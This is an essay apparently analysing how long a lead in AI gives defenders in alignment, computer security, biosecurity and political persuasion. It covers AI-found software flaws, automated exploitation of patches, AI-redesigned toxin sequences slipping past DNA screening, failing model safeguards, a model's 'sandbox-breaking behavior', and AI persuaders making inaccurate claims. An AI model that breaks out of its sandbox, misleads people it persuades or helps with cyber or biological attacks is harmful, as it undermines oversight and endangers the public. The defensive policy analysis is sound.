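Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime critic of efforts to build superintelligence, thinks more months would not solve the problem. Mowshowitz quotes his view that people who work with AI systems on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people set on building it won't listen. He prefers a complete shutdown, but he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to agree to one.

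Another reason for pessimism is that some research can't be done in parallel. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of work in which each step depends on the one before. If it does, doubling the number of researchers would hardly shorten the work. Adding a very large number of AI copies would hardly shorten it either, unless each copy also thought much faster than a person.

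Some commenters on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* would also aim for much longer delays. One prefers a delay of more than 25 years, or heavy restrictions on computing power, which he thinks could provide 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another would use the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Kokotajlo replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population is almost impossible within 30 years. His reply weakens that plan, but it doesn't show that alignment can be solved sooner.

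If these critics are right, a lead of 6 or 12 months is decades too short, and adding a few months makes almost no difference. A government could still have reason to slow down, since it can't be sure they are right. Suppose it puts the risk without extra time at 75 per cent, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that 12 more months would not reduce it and a 70 per cent chance that they would reduce it to 40 per cent. The expected risk after 12 months is then 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 40 = 50.5 per cent, which is higher than 40 but much lower than 75.

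A leader that thinks its lead is far too short can also use that lead to gain more time. The roadmap suggests using AI systems to develop technology for verifying agreements between countries, and to produce demonstrations of danger that might make governments more willing to slow down. As a last resort, the leader could stop, let a rival overtake it, and offer the rival all its safety research. According to the roadmap, the rival probably wouldn't use the research well, and chief executives would probably reject the idea.

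## How much time defenders need in computer security

Defending computers against attackers who use AI is a more familiar job than alignment. Engineers find flaws in software, write fixes and get people to install them, and they can at least estimate how long each step takes. A leader in AI development can also let defenders use a new capability before attackers have it. Whether that head start is long enough depends on how quickly the fixes spread compared with the capability.

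### Why more effort helps attackers first

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, given equal effort. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the theory in a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, with rival armies in mind. Its two main variables are whether taking territory is easier than holding it and whether outsiders can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. According to a summary quoted in Cunningham's (2025) literature review, the theory predicts that as attack gets easier, states have more reason to fear each other, arms races become more intense and war becomes more likely. Tools that find software flaws are hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because the model that helps a company check its code also helps a criminal look for a way in.

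Later writers often express the balance as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. But the ratio can change as both sides spend more, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show with a simple model of computer security. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds D at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed:

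usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker has 9 it can use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has only 9 again, and it has none once the defender has found all 100. When both sides search a little, they find mostly different flaws, which helps the attacker, but a large enough search by the defender leaves little to exploit.

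The formula also shows how a head start helps defenders. Suppose each side can find 20 of the 100 flaws, which leaves attackers with 16 that defenders missed. If a new model lets both sides find 50, attackers have 25. If defenders get the model first and find 80 while attackers still find 20, attackers have only 4. When attackers catch up and also find 80, they have 16, the same number as at the start.

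The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. The release notes for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, provide some evidence of this. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenSSH's developers have seen several cases where somebody independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. This overlap helps defenders who have fixed the bug, but if they haven't, attackers are more likely to find it too. The model also treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice most of the time is spent closing the flaw after it has been found.

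### The time before a capability spreads

Better chips and methods make it cheaper every year to train a model of a given quality. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two consequences. The developers who spend most use the savings to train stronger models than anyone had before, so they usually reach a dangerous capability first. Developers with less money can later afford to train models that only the leaders could afford before.

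An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 to train in 2021. Chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given capability about every six and a half months. A developer could then spend about $80 million to match a model that had cost $1 billion two years earlier. Costs may fall at a different rate for other kinds of AI.

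Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments may be able to restrict frontier models, because training them takes huge amounts of compute. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is much harder to restrict because it keeps getting cheaper to achieve, so the controls would have to become more and more invasive. She would rather prepare during the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Developers can lengthen this period by keeping their strongest models closed, and researchers can help defenders start earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities more clearly.

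Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from large cyberattacks. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call the general aim societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

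A head start protects people only if defenders build and install their defences before the capability spreads. In the account in months, the adaptation buffer takes the place of the allowed delay:

safety margin = adaptation buffer − time to find, fix and install

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The clearest real test began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic had not trained the model for security work, and according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Within about a month of testing, the model had found thousands of apparently serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, 99 per cent of which still needed fixing. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for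 27 years.

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). The programme began with about 50 partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

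By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

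Even 200 organisations are a small share of those that need protection. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. Until they have them, most depend on fixes that others write.

### From a found flaw to an installed fix

Companies now fix their own code much faster. Microsoft released about 100 security fixes a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. Hackaday reports that Microsoft credits AI tools for the volume. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

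Open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, has fared worse because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scans this software with its models and reports the vulnerabilities it finds to the maintainers. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from a later update of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

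| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while the number of reports grew by about 650 a month. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived.

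That is probably too gloomy, because the backlog contains false reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and analysed 34. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But maintainers have to spend time on false reports too, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

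Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average may well leave out the flaws that take longer to patch. The company expected many more patches soon, since its policy normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, doubts some of Project Glasswing's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could find only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in September, while its dashboard listed 421. By November the ledger showed 217 and the dashboard 629. He also found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. The project has therefore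 probably found fewer dangerous flaws than the headline numbers suggest. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws after seven months.

A patch protects nobody until people install it, and the dashboard does not track installation. How quickly fixes reach users varies greatly. In October a researcher showed that eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the certificates browsers use to check websites, had created secret keys that anyone could guess. Google blocked the affected certificates in Chrome within two hours of the report, and Mozilla did the same for Firefox in under three. Hackaday expects other software that trusts the certificates to take far longer. Connected devices that run for 20 years are at the slow end, and the head of Deutsche Telekom's IoT business discusses them in an interview listed in Help Net Security's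 *Week in review* (2026).

### When others reach the same capability

For misuse, the buffer ends when attackers can get the capability without safeguards. Another company's comparable model doesn't end it if that company keeps the model closed, because the company can still monitor users, block requests and close accounts. A comparable model appeared within weeks of Mythos Preview, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete one of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

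In September 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, which it classed as its first model to reach the critical level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to relax the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. This lets far more people use the model for other work than Project Glasswing does, but defenders' buffer lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. In June, Anthropic said it knew of no developer that yet had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview generally.

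Open-weight models remove these controls permanently. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that test particular skills, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran long simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as a Claude model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. They also have no active defenders, so they don't show how the models would do against a well-protected network.

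A lag of 4 to 7 months from April would have made a model like Mythos Preview available to everyone between August and November 2026. AISI warns against that inference, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Kimi K3's large lag on cyber attacks supports the warning. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after its April announcement. If one of them released its model without adequate safeguards, the buffer would end then. Most defenders had already lost the first six weeks of the buffer, when Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally. A hostile state whose own developers had such a model could use it before any release.

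A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much stronger the frontier models are. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. With a doubling time of four months, it could handle tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long. The jumps in April suggest that task length is now doubling faster than every eight months. If so, defenders would have more new kinds of attack to prepare for in the same number of months.

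### Exposure in a fast and a slow sector

Suppose defenders find a flaw at month 0 and its developer releases a fix at month 1. From then on, users update a constant share u of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. Attackers get an equally good model at month 5 and find the same flaw. The share of systems still exposed at month t is:

exposed = (1 − u)^(t − 1)

The table compares a fast sector with a slow one. Users update 60 per cent of the remaining systems each month in the fast sector, such as browsers and cloud services, and 10 per cent in the slow one, such as hospital equipment or water plants. Both rates are assumptions.

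| Attackers catch up at | Still exposed, fast sector | Still exposed, slow sector |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 6% | 73% |
| Month 5 | 3% | 66% |
| Month 7 | 0.4% | 53% |
| Month 12 | under 0.01% | 31% |

To limit exposure to 5 per cent of systems, the fast sector (browsers) needs 4.3 months and the slow one (water plants) needs about 29. A buffer of 5 months therefore gives a safety margin of about +0.7 months for browsers and −24 months for water plants.

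Extending the buffer from 5 months to 12 would reduce exposure in the slow sector from 66 to 31 per cent. If its users instead updated 30 per cent of the remaining systems each month, exposure would fall further, to 24 per cent, within the original 5 months. If overworked maintainers needed three months instead of one to write the fix, 16 per cent of the fast sector and 81 per cent of the slow one would still be exposed at month 5.

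The example is optimistic because it assumes that attackers can't use the flaw until they find it themselves. Publishing a fix gives them a strong hint, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software. Help Net Security reports that Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its security firm, found at least one criminal or hostile operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Attackers like these can start at month 1. A week after the fix comes out, about 80 per cent of the fast sector and almost all of the slow one are still exposed. Anthropic's policy of waiting around 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of the flaw helps less if a machine can work them out from the patch.

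This makes finding flaws early less useful. Defenders with a head start can choose when to publish a fix and prepare users for it, but many users still install it after attackers have seen it. Some organisations have responded by speeding up patching. In November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish reviewing them. But patching quickly also has risks. In April, Microsoft released a routine security update that could make some servers restart repeatedly, and the company had to issue emergency fixes.

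Exposed systems also aren't always attacked. By mid-November, researchers had catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws in 2026, but only about 200 of them were on CISA's list of flaws that attackers had used. Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that VulnCheck found no year-on-year growth in the number of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Defenders can therefore reduce their risk considerably by fixing the flaws on such lists first. But these counts cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and the first half of 2026 was too early to show what attackers will do with an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview.

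### Whether defenders win in the long run

Anthropic hopes that defenders will have a permanent advantage, and the best argument for one is that developers can check their code before anyone else can attack it. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check code before release. Companies can also use such models to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. Garfinkel and Dafoe reach the same conclusion, provided that defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems and do so faster than programmers add new ones. Eventually, according to an article in War on the Rocks, the defender will "leave behind nothing for the attacker to exploit".

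The opposing argument is that many old systems never get the fixes. Their makers may have stopped supporting them, or their owners may not know they exist. In November SonicWall urged customers to replace its sixth-generation firewalls immediately. Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 until October 2027 because many people still use it, but that only postpones the problem. If 10 per cent of a sector's systems never receive an update, at least 10 per cent stay exposed however long the lead is. Better tools for finding flaws may even make these systems less safe, because attackers can use patches for later versions to find weaknesses that the old ones share.

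The optimists have the stronger case for software that has an active maintainer and updates itself, where a few months of head start can help a lot. Their case is much weaker for neglected equipment, because its owners have to replace it, disconnect it, or rely on protections that don't depend on a patch, such as two-factor authentication and good logs. A government with a lead of six months or a year would probably improve security more by paying maintainers and replacing old equipment than by extending its lead by a few months.

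## How much time defenders need against biological threats

Defenders against biological attack probably need a longer head start than browser makers do, because respirators, vaccine doses and air filters must be manufactured and delivered, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. These defenders are mostly concerned about terrorists. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that powerful states have little military use for a virus that spreads slowly and can't be aimed, and that they share an interest in keeping such viruses from everyone else. The important period is again the adaptation buffer, which here begins when an AI system can first give serious help with a biological weapon.

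### Why many analysts think attackers have the advantage

An attacker needs to succeed only once, because a contagious disease then spreads by itself. Defenders have to protect nearly everybody, including people who don't believe they are in danger. If infections double every four days, defenders who start 20 days later will face 32 times as many (2⁵).

The skills needed are also spreading. Esvelt cites research finding that other laboratories typically reproduce an advance from a leading biology laboratory within a year, undergraduates after about five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. Open-weight AI models trail closed ones by only a few months, which is far shorter than these times. But if AI can do the work of an experienced teacher, the later stages could go much faster.

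Very few people seem to want to use these skills for an attack. Twist Bioscience, a large maker of custom DNA, has referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. James Diggans, the company's head of biosecurity, thinks the number of people really trying to misuse the technology "may be very close to zero". Esvelt worries about the exceptions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited a trained virologist in 1987 and started a biological weapons programme three years later. The cult is evidence that such people exist, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, which suggests that the work is hard.

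### What AI adds for novices

The best evidence on novices is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

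AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with both no benefit and more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

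The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because fewer participants finished than expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. With so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants also had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. On the other hand, the trial left out some steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

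The models in the trial are also old. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only in its last two weeks, and frontier models have improved for more than a year since then. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, passed GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general capability in April 2026. If usefulness in biology follows general capability, the trial measured roughly the help that open-weight models can now give, rather than the help the best closed models could give without their safeguards. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

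### What AI adds for experts

People with training can get more out of a model because they notice when it is wrong. Anthropic has a lower risk threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for help with new ones. In 2026 the company has treated its strongest models as having reached only the lower threshold.

Part of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, comes from an exercise described in the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Experts had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model, and 27 of the 32 thought they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how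 new an idea was.

The model saves experts a great deal of time but doesn't yet replace their judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have met that threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to this threshold, which covers novel weapons, among the changes made by August, so "below CB-2" may not mean the same thing in system cards from different months.

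Known cases of suspected misuse also involve trained people. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that state-backed research groups were among the users it caught. This is some evidence against Esvelt's view that states have little interest in such weapons, although potentially dangerous research need not be aimed at causing a pandemic.

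As long as only closed models can give this help, their developers can restrict it. Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Anthropic's newest model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Life scientists can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, but it depends on filters. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

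### Delay: a flaw that defenders found first

Esvelt groups the defences under three aims: delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities, detecting an outbreak early, and defending people from infection. Delay depends partly on the companies that make DNA to order. They compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Esvelt estimates that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

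In October 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether AI could defeat this screening. They used freely available software to change a known toxin's sequence while keeping its structure. When they sent the new sequences to four DNA companies, nearly all of the sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At a workshop, Horvitz showed the results to the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, who advised him not to distribute them.

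The researchers treated the weakness like an unknown flaw in software and told only those who could help fix it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they and their partners worked confidentially for 10 months to develop patches. They published in the journal *Science* on 2 October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the fix. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023, so the public learned of the problem about 23 months after Microsoft did. Researchers who want the sensitive data still have to apply to a non-profit organisation, which checks who they are and why they need it.

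The team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the patched software still missed a small fraction of them, WBHM reports. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it isn't clear how many would have been harmful. Predicting which newly designed proteins would be dangerous is a harder problem, according to a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre. Software that looks for a resemblance to known threats can't be relied on to do this.

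This is the clearest measured case of biological defenders using a head start, and the time it took is encouraging. A 10-month fix would have a safety margin of 6 − 10 = −4 months with a 6-month buffer, and 18 − 10 = +8 months with an 18-month buffer. The defenders had a head start because they looked for the weakness first and kept quiet about it, not because anyone had a lead in AI. The design software was already open to everybody, so a longer American lead over China would not have given them more time.

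Patching the screening software also doesn't affect orders from suppliers that don't screen them. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* says screening makes known dangerous sequences harder to get from *participating* companies. Closing this gap takes laws and enforcement in many countries. In the United States, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act was still a proposal when Microsoft called for stronger screening requirements in June, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*.

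### Detect: warning before people fall ill

Most health systems notice a new disease when unusual patients arrive. Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft and looking for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. Such a system could find a virus that nobody had thought to test for, including one that spreads for years before it causes symptoms.

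He estimated in 2022 that monitoring all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at large airports around the world could cost as little as tens of millions. The sequencing technology exists, and SecureBio, a non-profit he co-founded, already has a detection programme. A government with the money ready could probably cover its busiest airports within a year or so. Detecting a threat is much less useful, though, if people have no protective equipment.

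### Defend: equipment, air and vaccines

Esvelt would first protect the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and health care. By his narrower count, they are about a tenth of Americans. He wants them to have powered respirators comfortable enough to wear all day and reliable enough that people would go to work during a very deadly pandemic. In 2022 nobody had developed suitable equipment at a reasonable cost, but he thought developing it would take no fundamental advance.

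He puts the cost of stockpiling and distributing equipment for a seventh of the population at under $300 per person. If that means per worker, the United States would pay about $15 billion for about 49 million workers. Production could take longer than raising the money. Factories making 3 million respirators a month would need about 16 months to supply every worker, so a lead of 18 months would be just long enough if the design and the factories were ready on the first day.

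Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Ventilation helps, and a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs but barely penetrates skin or eyes may help too. Esvelt reports that overhead lamps could remove more than 90 per cent of airborne and surface pathogens within seconds. But when he wrote, there had been few safety studies, nobody had shown how much the light reduces infection among people, and lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. The cheaper LED versions needed to become at least 50 times as efficient, and would then still have to be installed in millions of buildings.

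Researchers can design a vaccine within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome, but testing, approving, making and distributing it takes far longer. For COVID-19, scientists published the genome on 11 January 2020 and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. The G7 countries' 100 Days Mission aims to cut that time to 100 days.

A vaccine developed in 100 days could still come too late. In the 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, it infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt argues that a virus released in several airports at once would spread even faster. He also thinks a capable attacker could choose or design a virus that known vaccines don't stop. This is a strong reason not to rely on vaccines alone. Faster vaccines could still help,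 though, because respirators and clean air can slow an outbreak long enough for a vaccine to reach people.

### Whether AI helps the defence more

Optimists can point out that the same AI tools help defenders. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes proteins designed to capture a dangerous agent so that a test can detect it, and others that attach to influenza or the COVID-19 virus and might become treatments. Horvitz expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come in medicine, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

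Many of these gains come at the stage that is already fast. If designing a vaccine takes one day out of 326, an AI system that designs it instantly saves only one day. AI would help much more if it shortened trials or improved manufacturing. It would also help if it found vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, because governments could test and stockpile those before an outbreak.

The better argument for optimism is that practical skill is still a barrier. A novice who downloads a strong model gets its advice at once, but the Hong trial suggests that good advice is far from enough to make an experiment succeed. If so, defenders against biological threats have more time than the lag between leading models and open-weight ones, perhaps years more. That extra time could end abruptly, for instance if automated laboratories began doing the work that novices find hard. The skill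 barrier also gives little protection against trained scientists, who already have the skill and mainly gain speed from a model.

### What fits into a lead of 6 to 18 months

The table gives rough judgements of what defenders could finish if a leader in AI could keep dangerous biological help from attackers for 6 to 18 months, assuming defenders had the money from the start. Six months is close to the present American lead over China, and 18 months is in the middle of the range that Anthropic wants.

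| Defence | What takes the time | In 6 months | In 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for DNA screening software | Developing and distributing the fix | Probably not | Yes |
| Screening by all DNA suppliers | Laws and enforcement in many countries | No | In some countries |
| Early warning at airports | Equipment, staff and data sharing | A few large airports | Most large airports |
| Better respirators for essential workers | Design, then production | No | Only with a finished design |
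| Germicidal light in shared buildings | Safety studies, cheaper lamps, installation | No | No |
| Vaccine production | Building factories and keeping them ready | No | Partly |

A vaccine against an unknown virus isn't in the table because nobody can start designing it until the virus appears. A lead can only give defenders time to prepare the factories and testing rules.

For the defences that take longest to build, the rate of building matters much more than the length of the lead. Suppose germicidal lamps were already safe and cheap, and each year owners installed them in 10 per cent of the shared buildings that still lacked them. Coverage would be 5 per cent after 6 months and 15 per cent after 18, and would take about 15 years to reach 80 per cent. If owners installed them three times as fast, coverage would be 16 per cent after 6 months, slightly more than an extra year of lead would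 achieve at the slower rate. It would reach 80 per cent in four and a half years.

Governments therefore need to pay for respirators, clean air, vaccine factories and universal screening regardless of who leads in AI, and to start before a model crosses the next threshold. The spending would still be worthwhile if the AI threat turned out to be small. Esvelt cites an estimate that ordinary infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or around $2,000 per worker, so employers might pay for much of the equipment in their buildings once someone has shown that it is safe and works.

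## How much a lead helps to protect public information

Information integrity means that people can tell what is true, who is speaking, and whether an opinion that looks popular really is. AI can damage it by producing false claims, impersonating people or filling a discussion with fake participants. Propagandists can post a model's text as it is, whereas someone using a model's advice to make a virus also needs laboratory skill. Most of the evidence suggests that propagandists don't need a frontier model, so a lead in AI probably wouldn't delay them.

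### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

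Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

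Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, but could make its claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate with this instruction and 78 per cent with other instructions. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people, because a large Llama model became no more convincing when the researchers told it to make things up.

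By these figures, American developers would gain roughly 1.9 points in persuasion (log₁₀ 16 × 1.59) if they put their whole 16-fold compute advantage into a more persuasive model. The small Llama model gained more than that from better post-training.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated the position again. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters had weeks to prepare and chose the issues themselves.

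| Persuader | Shift in points, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It sent an average of 294 words per reply almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Open-weight models can write quickly too, so a leading developer can't stop others from having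 this advantage.

Participants rarely noticed errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

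### From the laboratory to an election

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

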